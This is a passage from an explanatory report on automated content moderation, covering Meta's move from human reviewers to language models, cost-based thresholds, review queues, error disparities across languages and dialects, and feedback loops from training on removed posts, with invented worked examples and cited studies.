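The main advantage of a policy-reading model is that when a rule changes, staff can edit a paragraph and the next decision will use the new text. For example, Meta extended its ban on instructions for extreme weight loss to posts without eating-disorder terms. A classifier trained under the old rule would have learned from examples like the fruit-juice videos that such posts are allowed, so Meta would have to relabel those examples, collect new ones and retrain it. Staff still need freshly labelled posts to test whether the policy-reading model applies the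 new text correctly, because a small change in wording can affect cases nobody had in mind.

This advantage shrinks if the model has also learned from old decisions. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Such a model may keep applying an old rule, or repeat reviewers' habitual mistakes, even when this conflicts with the written rules it is given.

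Having a model read the rules for every post is expensive. Providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose the rules take up 3,000 tokens and each post 200, and a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens and a large one $3. At these invented prices, judging a million posts would cost $320 with the small model and $9,600 with the large one, not counting the charge for the model's answers. If the model also had to read 50 earlier comments of 50 tokens each for every post, the cost would rise by more than three-quarters.

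A platform can save most of this money by using the models in sequence. A cheap classifier scores all one million posts and passes on the 50,000 most suspicious. The small language model checks these for $16 and passes the 5,000 hardest cases to the large one, which costs another $48. The total is $64 plus the cost of the classifier. But the language models don't check any posts that the classifier fails to pass on. If the classifier passes on 90% of the violating posts and the language models correctly identify 95% of those, overall recall is 85.5%, and even perfect language models couldn't raise it above 90%.

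Language models can also clear posts. TechRound reported that in 2025 Meta was using them to take apparently harmless posts out of reviewers' queues when the models' confidence was high. This saves reviewers' time, but a violating post that a model clears may get no human review.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists the models' known weaknesses, including difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language, bias, and hallucination, in which a model states something false or invents a detail. A model that receives only the third image in a series lacks context and can make the same mistake as the reviewer who removed the eating-disorder advice. Users can also hide instructions to the model inside a post.

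Performance in less-used languages is harder to judge. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier tools covered about 80 languages, but its announcement gives no error rates by language. The Board includes better moderation in these languages among the possible benefits but is still asking for research on it. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to publish guidance for the industry.

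### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

Meta had already said that language models would take over more of its review work, and on 19 March 2026 it announced that it would also rely less on outside contractors. These had included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make some decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

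According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and uses the system only once it has consistently performed better than existing methods. In early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. These results don't show how well a model would judge satire or political speech, which may be harder than solicitation and scams.

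Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that by June language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Some reports misreported this as a plan to automate 90% of all review. The Financial Times also reported that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied that money was the reason and pointed to tests in which its models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

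Meta repeated these two figures in July and again in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests". In the meantime, it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it isn't clear which model the figures apply to. Meta's statements also omit how many posts the tests included and who decided what counted as a mistake.

An average can also improve while results get worse for some users. Suppose reviewers make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in all other languages. If a model makes 720 in English and 150 in the others, its total of 870 is 13% lower than the reviewers' total, even though it makes 50% more mistakes outside English.

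Meta's best evidence from outside these tests is a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The timing fits, but Meta had also said it would begin using AI to measure prevalence, which could have affected the figures. The figures also don't show how many harmless posts the models removed.

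Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account in November. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts. Some teams had lost about half their staff. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anybody who could fix a mistake. These accounts come from a few unnamed people, some of whom may fear for their jobs, but staff are well placed to see failures that don't show up in an average.

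*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) also reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. Some of the increase may have come from more people hearing of the group and reporting their cases, and the count doesn't show how many takedowns were mistaken.

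Several political accounts faced restrictions that autumn. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. The company first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If the first explanation was even partly right, the case shows a weakness in using sharing patterns to detect harmful posts, because a large protest and a spam campaign can both produce a sudden burst of activity.

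In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts during the election. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that his accounts faced restrictions his opponent's did not. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The campaign of Lula's opponent later also complained of unfair treatment. Lula's campaign also objected that Meta's automatic translation had changed a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" to "future president". Portuguese has hundreds of millions of speakers, so mistakes this basic happen even in widely spoken languages.

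Wallace reports that Meta blamed its automated systems for most of these errors, but nobody has shown that the new language models caused them. It is also unclear whether the new models caused wrongful bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who lost an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers and whose appeal Meta rejected a week later. Meta replied that older tools had made all five bans the New York Times asked about. The new models may therefore not have caused those mistakes, but Meta's reply doesn't explain why the appeals failed to correct them.

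The cases are better evidence of how slowly people correct mistakes than of whether language models make more mistakes than people do. During the Brazilian dispute, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, a guarantee that other users do not have.

### How failures appear in the data

Each tool tends to fail in a recognisable way, and an auditor can look for the signs in records the platform already keeps or can easily collect.

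| Tool | What has gone wrong | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Edited copies escape | Users report many pictures whose distance from a banned one is just above the match limit |
| Hash matching | The database contains a harmless picture | One fingerprint causes many removals, and most appeals against them succeed |
| Classifier | Offenders have changed their language or tactics | Removals fall while user reports of the same offence rise |
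| Classifier | Scores have lost their calibration | In a random sample, far fewer than 80% of posts scored near 0.8 are violating |
| Policy-reading model | It misreads a language or a kind of humour | Successful appeals cluster in that language or among satirical accounts |
| Policy-reading model | A new model or instruction has changed its decisions | Verdicts on a fixed set of test posts change although the rule has not |
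| Reach trigger | Reviews come too late | Removed posts received most of their views while waiting for a decision |

Several of these signs depend on appeals, which are useful only if the model that removed a post doesn't also judge the appeal. Otherwise it will probably repeat its mistake, and the low rate of successful appeals will make it look accurate. Changes in user reports are ambiguous too, because people may stop reporting posts when they think nobody reads the reports.

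Brief failures are easy to miss in published figures. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very short time in the last quarter of 2025, although its rate of mistakes otherwise stayed about the same. If mistakes double for three days in a 92-day quarter, the quarterly total rises by about 3%. An auditor would need daily or hourly counts to notice the increase, and even then could miss a 90-minute suspension of a single account.

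## Setting thresholds and assigning cases to human reviewers

A filter gives each post a score, and the platform must decide how high a score justifies removal, which posts to send to reviewers and which of those they should see first. These choices are difficult because violating posts are rare. Even a filter that correctly passes 99.5% of innocent posts can be wrong in nearly half of its removals.

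### Why rare violations produce so many wrongful flags

On the invented platform described earlier, suppose the filter catches 62,000 of the day's 100,000 violating posts, a recall of 62%, and flags 0.5% of the 9.9 million innocent ones. That is 49,500 innocent posts, so:

precision = 62,000/(62,000 + 49,500) = 55.6%

If the platform removed every post the filter flagged, four in nine removals would be mistakes. Meta reports 91% precision for Facebook. To match that with the same recall, the filter could wrongly flag only about 6,100 posts a day, or 0.062% of harmless posts, which is an eighth of the current rate.

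Precision depends on the base rate. If 10% of posts were violating, the same filter would have a precision of 93%. A vendor that tests its filter on a collection in which half the examples are violating will therefore report a higher precision than customers can expect on ordinary posts.

*SITO* (2026) calculates what share of flags would be correct for a commercial text-safety service that wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English messages. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of its flags for bullying, social engineering and recruiting people to move stolen money would be correct. The harmless messages were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the service would probably do better on ordinary posts. It wrongly flagged no messages in three other categories, but each contained fewer than 120 harmless English messages, so the true error rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate,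 only one flag in five would be correct.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on real posts. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and about 0.29% were hateful. The researchers found no threshold at which the classifiers had both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many that were not. Newer models may do better, but the labellers agreed only moderately about what was hateful.

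The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, that would be 32,000 tweets, of which roughly 1,450 would be hateful. Removing all 32,000 would make no sense because over 95% of them would not be hateful, but reviewers would find hateful tweets far more often among them than in the full million.

### Deriving thresholds from costs

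To set a threshold, a platform has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 9 to a wrongful removal and 1 to a missed violating post, so it would accept up to nine misses to avoid one wrongful removal. Let p be the probability that a particular post violates the rules. Removing the post has an expected penalty of 9(1 − p), and leaving it up has an expected penalty of p. The two are equal at p = 0.9, so the platform should remove posts with p above 0.9 and leave the rest up.

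Now add a reviewer who is always right and costs 0.3 per case. The platform should choose the cheapest of three options:

| Probability of violating | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.30 | Leave up |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Remove |

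Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when p is above 0.3. It also has a lower expected loss than removal as long as 9(1 − p) is above 0.3, which holds when p is below 0.967. The platform should therefore leave posts up when p is below 0.3, review them when it is between 0.3 and 0.967, and remove them automatically when it is higher.

This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents the rule with a cost of 1 for either kind of mistake and a cost of c for passing a case to a reviewer, so software should decide only when p is below c or above 1 − c. With c at 0.3, it would remove posts with p above 0.7. The higher cost of wrongful removals raises that limit to 0.967. The formulas for unequal costs in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013)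 give the same result.

Reviewers make mistakes, so review is less valuable than it appears in the table. If they misjudge one post in ten, whether violating or innocent, the expected loss from a review rises to 0.3 + 0.1 × [9(1 − p) + p]. Review is then the best choice only when p is between 0.667 and 0.951. The platform would leave up more doubtful posts and automatically remove more of the highest-scoring ones.

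Companies must judge how bad it is to remove a harmless post compared with missing a harmful one. This is a judgement about speech and safety that no dataset contains, and a company makes it whenever it picks a threshold, even if it never discusses it. Without reviewers, removing posts whose estimated probability of being harmful is above 0.5 treats a wrongful removal as just as bad as a miss, while a threshold of 0.95 treats it as 19 times as bad. An auditor can use this calculation to ask whether the company agrees with the ratio its threshold implies.

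### Child abuse material and satire

For child abuse material, a miss might have a weight of 1,000, while a wrongful removal still has a weight of 9. Without reviewers, the platform should remove any post with a probability above 0.9% of containing such material. With perfect reviewers, it should review posts between 0.03% and 96.7% and automatically remove those above 96.7%. The upper threshold is unchanged because it depends only on the weights of review and wrongful removal.

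That last result assumes that reviewers decide instantly. But people can see and copy the picture while it waits for review, so the platform should hide it before reviewing it. Closing the account or reporting its owner to the police needs a separate and much higher threshold, because either would harm a parent who posted a photograph of a baby in the bath far more than losing the post would. Review also does more harm here because distressing material affects moderators' mental health, as Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation*. This is another reason to use hash matching for known pictures.

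Satire calls for the opposite approach. A joke that quotes a politician's threat can look like a threat, and removing it suppresses political criticism. If the platform weights a wrongful removal at 30 and a miss at 1, and reviewers misjudge one post in ten, it should leave satire up when the probability that it breaks the rules is below 0.846, send it to reviewers between 0.846 and 0.985, and remove it automatically only above 0.985. It would leave up a post with an 80% chance of breaking the rules. But the software must first recognise that a post may be satire, and it is often bad at this.

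### When the scores are wrong

All these thresholds depend on the score being a true probability. Suppose only 70% of posts with a score of 0.97 are violating. The platform removes them automatically, expecting a cost of 0.27 each, but the actual cost is 2.7, nine times the cost of a review. Scores that are too low also raise costs. If half of the posts scoring 0.2 are violating, the platform leaves them up at a cost of 0.5 each when a review would have cost 0.3.

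*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects to Chow's rule because it needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A platform can instead choose thresholds from the error rates on labelled cases. It can draw several hundred random posts with scores close to each threshold and have careful reviewers label them. If 97% of 400 such posts break the rules, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, small enough to rule out a true figure of 90%.

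Software can also correct the scores, but the best method varies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested several methods on language models that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. For users' prompts, most models did best with a method that gives the model a blank input, measures its bias towards one verdict and corrects for it. For chatbots' replies, adjusting the confidence of all the scores by a common factor helped more. A platform would have to repeat such tests on its own posts.

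### Too few reviewers

The cost calculation may send more posts to reviewers than they can handle. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that Facebook received 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers. That is about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

Suppose 100,000 of the posts on a platform each day break its rules, and its reviewers can check 60,000 posts a day. The platform sends them the 60,000 posts with the highest scores, and 45,000 of these break the rules. The flags therefore have a precision of 75% and a recall of 45%. Perfect reviewers would clear the 15,000 flagged posts that don't break the rules, but nobody would review the other 55,000 posts that do.

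To get back to 62% recall, the platform would have to review all 111,500 posts that the filter flagged in the first example. Only 17,000 (33%) of the extra 51,500 posts are violating. If each review counts as 0.3 of a miss, these reviews would be equivalent to 15,450 misses and prevent 17,000, so they are barely worth doing. Doubling the staff would therefore be much less useful than one would expect from the first 60,000 reviews.

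A shortage of reviewers should also lower the threshold for automatic removal. If the last post that reviewers reach each day has a 50% chance of being violating, then reviewing any other post means giving up a review worth 0.5. Using 0.5 in place of 0.3, the platform should review posts whose probability of violating is between 0.5 and 0.944, and automatically remove posts above 0.944. Understaffing therefore increases both misses and wrongful removals, even if the company sets its thresholds sensibly.

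The numbers of posts and available reviewers also vary from hour to hour. Lykouris and Weng describe the usual practice as setting two fixed thresholds and sending the posts between them to reviewers. On busy days, posts then wait too long, and on quiet days, reviewers have time for posts that the thresholds exclude. They propose sending a post to reviewers only if the harm that a review is likely to prevent exceeds the harm from making other posts wait longer. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue, though they assumed that reviewers always judge correctly.

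### Which post to review first

Once posts are in a queue, the order matters because violating posts collect views while they wait. Here are three invented posts, with severity on a scale where spam counts as 1:

| Waiting post | Score | Severity | Expected views | Score × severity | Score × views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam advertisement | 0.95 | 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 190 |
| Graphic video | 0.60 | 5 | 10,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
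| Threat to one person | 0.50 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

Ordering by score puts the spam first, ordering by severity puts the threat first, and ordering by expected views puts the video first. Ordering by score finds the most violating posts per review, so it gives the best precision and recall. Ordering by views reduces prevalence most. Neither gets the threat to a reviewer quickly, and multiplying all three numbers would still put the video first. A threat can do its harm with a single view, so it makes sense to keep a separate queue for threats, with reviewers reserved for it.

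Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe how Facebook estimated the value of a review from the post's severity, its predicted views and the time the review would take. A reviewer who can judge thirty short comments in the time it takes to watch one video should watch the video only if it is likely to do more harm than the comments combined.

They used a simulator to test changes before Facebook made them. In one test, a post's priority was its predicted views, multiplied by a weight if the post seemed to be about civic issues, health or COVID. With a weight of 4, reviewers covered these topics much better, with at least half of the possible gain, and overall coverage of popular posts fell only modestly. Another test raised a case's priority the longer it waited. Fewer cases missed their deadlines, but the most urgent ones took longer.

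*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn has ordered its review queue by score alone and Meta by score multiplied by recent views. A third method multiplies the score by predicted future views. Its weakness is that nobody knows at first which posts will become popular.

Suppose two posts are equally likely to violate the rules. A text post will get 2 views an hour for five hours, or 10 in total. A new video will get 3 views in its first hour, then has an equal chance of getting either none or 6 an hour for the next four hours. Its expected total is 15, so it ranks first on both of Meta's signals, recent views and predicted views. But if the reviewer spends the first hour on the text post, the video may by then have stopped getting views and no longer need a review.

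Gocmen and colleagues therefore add the views from the last period to a capped prediction of future views, and multiply the sum by the score. The cap keeps posts with a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the queue. In simulations with the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, reviewing posts in this order led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating posts than the existing methods. Reviewers could prevent the same number of views with 11% to 20% fewer hours. However, the violation probabilities were random numbers, and the gain was smaller in a simulation of advertisements. Two of the researchers work at Meta, but the paper doesn't report a trial on the company's platforms.

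A better-ordered review queue can't make up for a serious shortage of moderators. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue ordered by hate score and early engagement, using the numbers of moderators that X had reported. They assumed that moderators acted soon after tweets were posted and removed every hateful one they reviewed. Even so, the queue prevented an average of only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The researchers estimated that preventing 80% of this engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of X's annual revenue. In reality, about 80% of hateful tweets were still online after five months, and those with more engagement were no more likely to be gone.

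### Meta's change in 2025

In January 2025, Meta decided to limit automated enforcement mainly to illegal material and severe violations, and to rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that the company raised its thresholds, switched off systems that made too many mistakes and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks.

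The effects appeared within months. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) gives these figures for Facebook:

| Measure | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam removals | 730 million | 366 million |
| Fake accounts removed | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
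| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% |

Facebook removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, the fewest since 2018. Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States had halved, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%.

The number of mistaken removals can fall without any improvement in accuracy. If a company makes 100 million removals and 15% are wrong, it makes 15 million mistakes. If it makes half as many removals with the same error rate, it makes 7.5 million. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, and Social Media Today both argued that Meta's numbers looked better partly because the company was looking for fewer violations.

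Meta's precision figures partly address this objection, since removing fewer posts doesn't by itself raise precision. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and about 91% and 92%, respectively, by mid-2026. The number of mistakes is still large. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that 2025 quarter.

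But a platform can raise precision by raising its threshold, without making the filter any better at telling violating posts from innocent ones. If the invented platform removes only the 60,000 highest-scoring posts instead of all 111,500, wrongful removals fall from 49,500 to 15,000 and precision rises from 55.6% to 75%. The number of violating posts left up also rises, from 38,000 to 55,000.

Precision doesn't measure those extra misses because staff estimate it only from posts Meta has acted on, as the company's *Precision* (2025) explains. Meta publishes no estimate of recall.

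The best public evidence about missed harmful posts is prevalence, which rose only slightly in absolute terms. In relative terms, the midpoint of the bullying estimate rose by about 15%, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by nearly 40%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March. It acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes had contributed to the rise in violent content, and it attributed a further rise in the second quarter to those efforts.

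Later figures are harder to interpret. Violent and graphic content on Facebook reached 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times its level at the end of 2024. Meta attributed the latest increase to real-world events and an earlier one, in the third quarter of 2025, largely to changes in how reviewers labelled samples. It also loosened its hate speech rules in early 2025, so some posts it would once have counted as violating no longer appear in any of these measures.

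Meta probably now removes far fewer posts by mistake, and users probably see somewhat more violent material as a result, though how much more is unclear. Meta could have measured the increase by keeping the old thresholds for a random share of posts and comparing how many views violating posts received under the old and new thresholds.

### Who bears the mistakes

A single threshold can affect groups of users very differently. Suppose the filter catches 62% of violating posts in both standard English and a dialect, but flags 0.5% of innocent posts in standard English and 1% in the dialect. If 1% of posts in each are violating, precision is 55.6% for standard English and 38.5% for the dialect. If only one post in twenty is in the dialect, overall precision is still 54.4%, which barely reflects the dialect's lower precision.

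Two studies from 2019 found this kind of disparity for tweets in African American English. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the tweets. Labellers called a tweet offensive significantly less often when Sap's team told them its likely dialect.

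Newer studies still find this problem. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used toxicity model, which scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, which often flagged replies opposing hate speech, reclaimed slurs, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. The services also missed hate expressed without slurs, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. A group can therefore have its harmless posts removed and still see abuse aimed at it. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because raising it lets through more abuse and lowering it removes more harmless posts.

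Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested how well five open systems ranked harmful messages above harmless ones that used similar words in eleven languages. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company in the field, but the systems and test collections are public.

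They also warn against comparing only wrongful flags. A filter that can't process Arabic might flag no Arabic posts. It would then make no wrongful flags in Arabic, but it would leave Arabic speakers with no protection from harmful posts in their language.

A small test can show a gap that is due to chance or miss a real one. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), a moderation system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 in English. The gap is 8 percentage points, but a test with so few items could reliably detect only a gap of about 36 to 41 points. *SITO* found wrongful flags on 4.3% of original Ukrainian messages and 1.3% of English ones, and this difference could also be due to chance. An auditor needs about 4,700 innocent posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful-flag rates of 0.5% and 1%.

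Sending more posts from a badly served group to reviewers reduces wrongful removals, but *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that doing this for posts that mix languages will expose the communities that write this way to more scrutiny and longer delays. The platform also needs reviewers who can read the posts. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, while a similar result in Arabic required at least ten times as many. With the staff X had reported, hateful tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have gone almost unmoderated.

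## How training on removed posts distorts a filter

If a platform has too few reviewers for a language, the shortage also affects later versions of its filter. Posts that nobody reviews are never recorded as violations, so the next version has few examples of violations in that language to learn from. The same can happen with any kind of post that the current version tends to miss.

This is the selective labels problem, in which labels exist only for cases that an earlier decision selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release defendants at random, so a program that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for those kept in jail. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025)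 describes the general difficulty of having to test a new way of making decisions on data that the old way produced.

In moderation, the cases without labels are the posts that the filter, users and moderators all left alone. These labels are easier to fill in than the missing outcomes in bail decisions, because a reviewer can still read a post months later, while nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But platforms often store unflagged posts as clean, so harmful posts that everyone missed are labelled harmless. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in some missing labels with what experts consistently decide, provided their consistency comes from expertise. Unflagged posts rarely meet that condition, because usually no expert has looked at them.

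### How a blind spot grows

On the invented platform, 100,000 of each day's 10 million posts break the rules, and the filter catches 62% of them. Suppose 60,000 of the violating posts use familiar wording, such as open threats, and 40,000 use coded wording, such as "unalive" for "kill". The filter catches 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, and reviewers confirm every catch. The records then contain 54,000 violations with familiar wording and 8,000 with coded wording. Coded posts therefore make up 13% of the recorded violations, although they are 40% of all violations.

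The platform now trains a new version on these records. Coded wording appears in 80,000 posts, including jokes, support-group posts and posts by people trying to avoid wrongful removal. Half of the 80,000 are violating, but only 8,000, or 10% of the total, are labeled as violating. If nothing else distinguishes those 8,000 from the rest, the new version gives all 80,000 posts a score of 0.1, when the correct score is 0.5. The review threshold derived earlier is 0.3, so none of them reaches a reviewer.

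| | Violating posts | Old version catches | New version catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 60,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Coded wording | 40,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 62,000 | 54,000 |
| True recall | | 62% | 54% |
| Recall measured on the version's own removals | | 100% | 100% |

The last row stays at 100% because a violating post enters the records only if the filter catches it. A calibration check on the stored labels would also show no problem, since exactly 10% of the posts that score 0.1 have a violating label. Removals fall by 13%, which the company might take as a sign that users are behaving better. If staff tested the new version on the old version's removals, they would see a recall of 87%. That might alert them to the lost 8,000, but 87% is still far above the true recall.

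The next round of training makes recovery harder. No coded post in the second day's records has a violating label, so adding those records to the first day's lowers the share of coded posts labeled as violating from 10% to 5%. Training only on the second day's records lowers it to zero.

The drop in recall depends on the assumption that nothing else sets the 8,000 posts apart. If the old version had caught them because they all linked to the same site, the new version could learn to recognise the link and keep catching them. Recall would then stay at 62%, but the filter would still miss the other 32,000 coded posts.

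### Missed posts on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can check how many violating posts its records omit. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.7 million labels that the network's default moderation service put on posts in 2025. They read 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In the random sample, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, which gives it a recall of 22%.

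That recall figure is imprecise because the random sample contained only 27 harmful posts, 6 of which the service had labelled. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. The researchers also applied Bluesky's rules as outsiders, and its own moderators might read them less strictly.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), an overlapping team, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, tested the "unflagged means clean" assumption more directly. They picked the 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resembled a sample of labelled ones and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. A platform that stored all 1,000 as clean would train its next filter on 346 wrong labels, all for posts that are among the hardest to classify. The rate among ordinary unlabelled posts would be far lower.

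The labels are also very uneven. About 89% of the labels Singh and colleagues collected were for pornography or other sexual material. The typical "porn" label arrived within seven seconds of the post, while the typical "rude" label took more than eight days. A filter trained on these records would have many examples of sexual material and comparatively few of insults, though some of the imbalance may reflect what people post. Neither study shows that Bluesky has such a loop. An outside vendor, Hive, supplies the software that labels sexual and graphic posts.

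### Five kinds of feedback loop

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change the data from which it next learns. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five kinds of loop by what a decision changes. Their examples come mainly from lending, policing and college admissions, but each kind has a counterpart on a social platform:

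| Loop | What a decision changes | Example on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People leave after wrongful removals, so later data contain fewer examples of how they write |
| Individual | What people are like | An author breaks the rules less often after a deletion |
| Feature | What the system observes about people | A removal puts a strike on an account, which raises the score of its next post |
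| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | Demotion reduces a post's audience, and with it the number of comments |
| Model | Which examples enter the data | Missed posts enter the training data as harmless |

The worked example is a model loop, like the one that arises when police record crime only where they patrol. Several loops can run at once. For example, a wrongful removal can put a strike on an account, lead to a second removal and drive the author away. In one of the researchers' simulations, users left a platform if it didn't recommend a certain item to them, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. A group less interested in the item shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

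### Reports from users

Users' reports can reveal violations that the filter scores near zero, but what people report also depends on whom they want to protect or silence.

*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments in which Americans read mock comments about one or both sides of a dispute and flagged those they would normally report. In the first, participants flagged 47.1% of the abusive comments and only 1.3% of the mildly critical ones. But they flagged abuse more often when it targeted their own side.

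The gap was large in an experiment with misogynistic comments about women on either side of the abortion debate. Participants flagged 65.4% of the abuse aimed at women who shared their view and 53.7% of the abuse aimed at women who did not. The paper reports that people were up to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own group, but that figure compares odds, and the share flagged in this experiment was only 22% higher. The bias varied between groups. In the experiment on political parties, Republicans flagged 54.9% of abuse against Republicans and 41.8% of abuse against Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46% of both.

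If one side makes up 90% of a platform's users, the rates from the abortion experiment imply that 64% of viewers would report abuse of the majority and 55% would report abuse of the minority. If both sides received equal amounts of abuse and every report counted as a label, 54% of the abuse labeled in the training data would be aimed at the majority. That distortion is fairly small, but it may be larger on real feeds, because the experiments asked people to go through every comment, while users normally choose whether to report anything. Enock and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful thing they saw.

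Hostile reporting can do more damage, even if reviewers treat everyone alike. For example, two groups might each publish 10,000 harmless posts. The first group's posts draw 100 reports, and the second's draw 1,000 because organised opponents report whatever they can. If reviewers wrongly uphold one report in ten for both groups, the first group gets 10 wrong labels and the second gets 100. A filter trained on these labels would learn to rate the second group's posts as ten times as likely to break the rules.

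False reporting is an old problem. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes "false flaggers" who sent made-up complaints to a project collecting harassment reports. In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of people who flag posts, one participant recalled groups of trolls banding together to get accounts suspended. Both papers show that hostile reporting happens, but neither measures how much of it ends up in any platform's training data.

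### Reviewers who see the score

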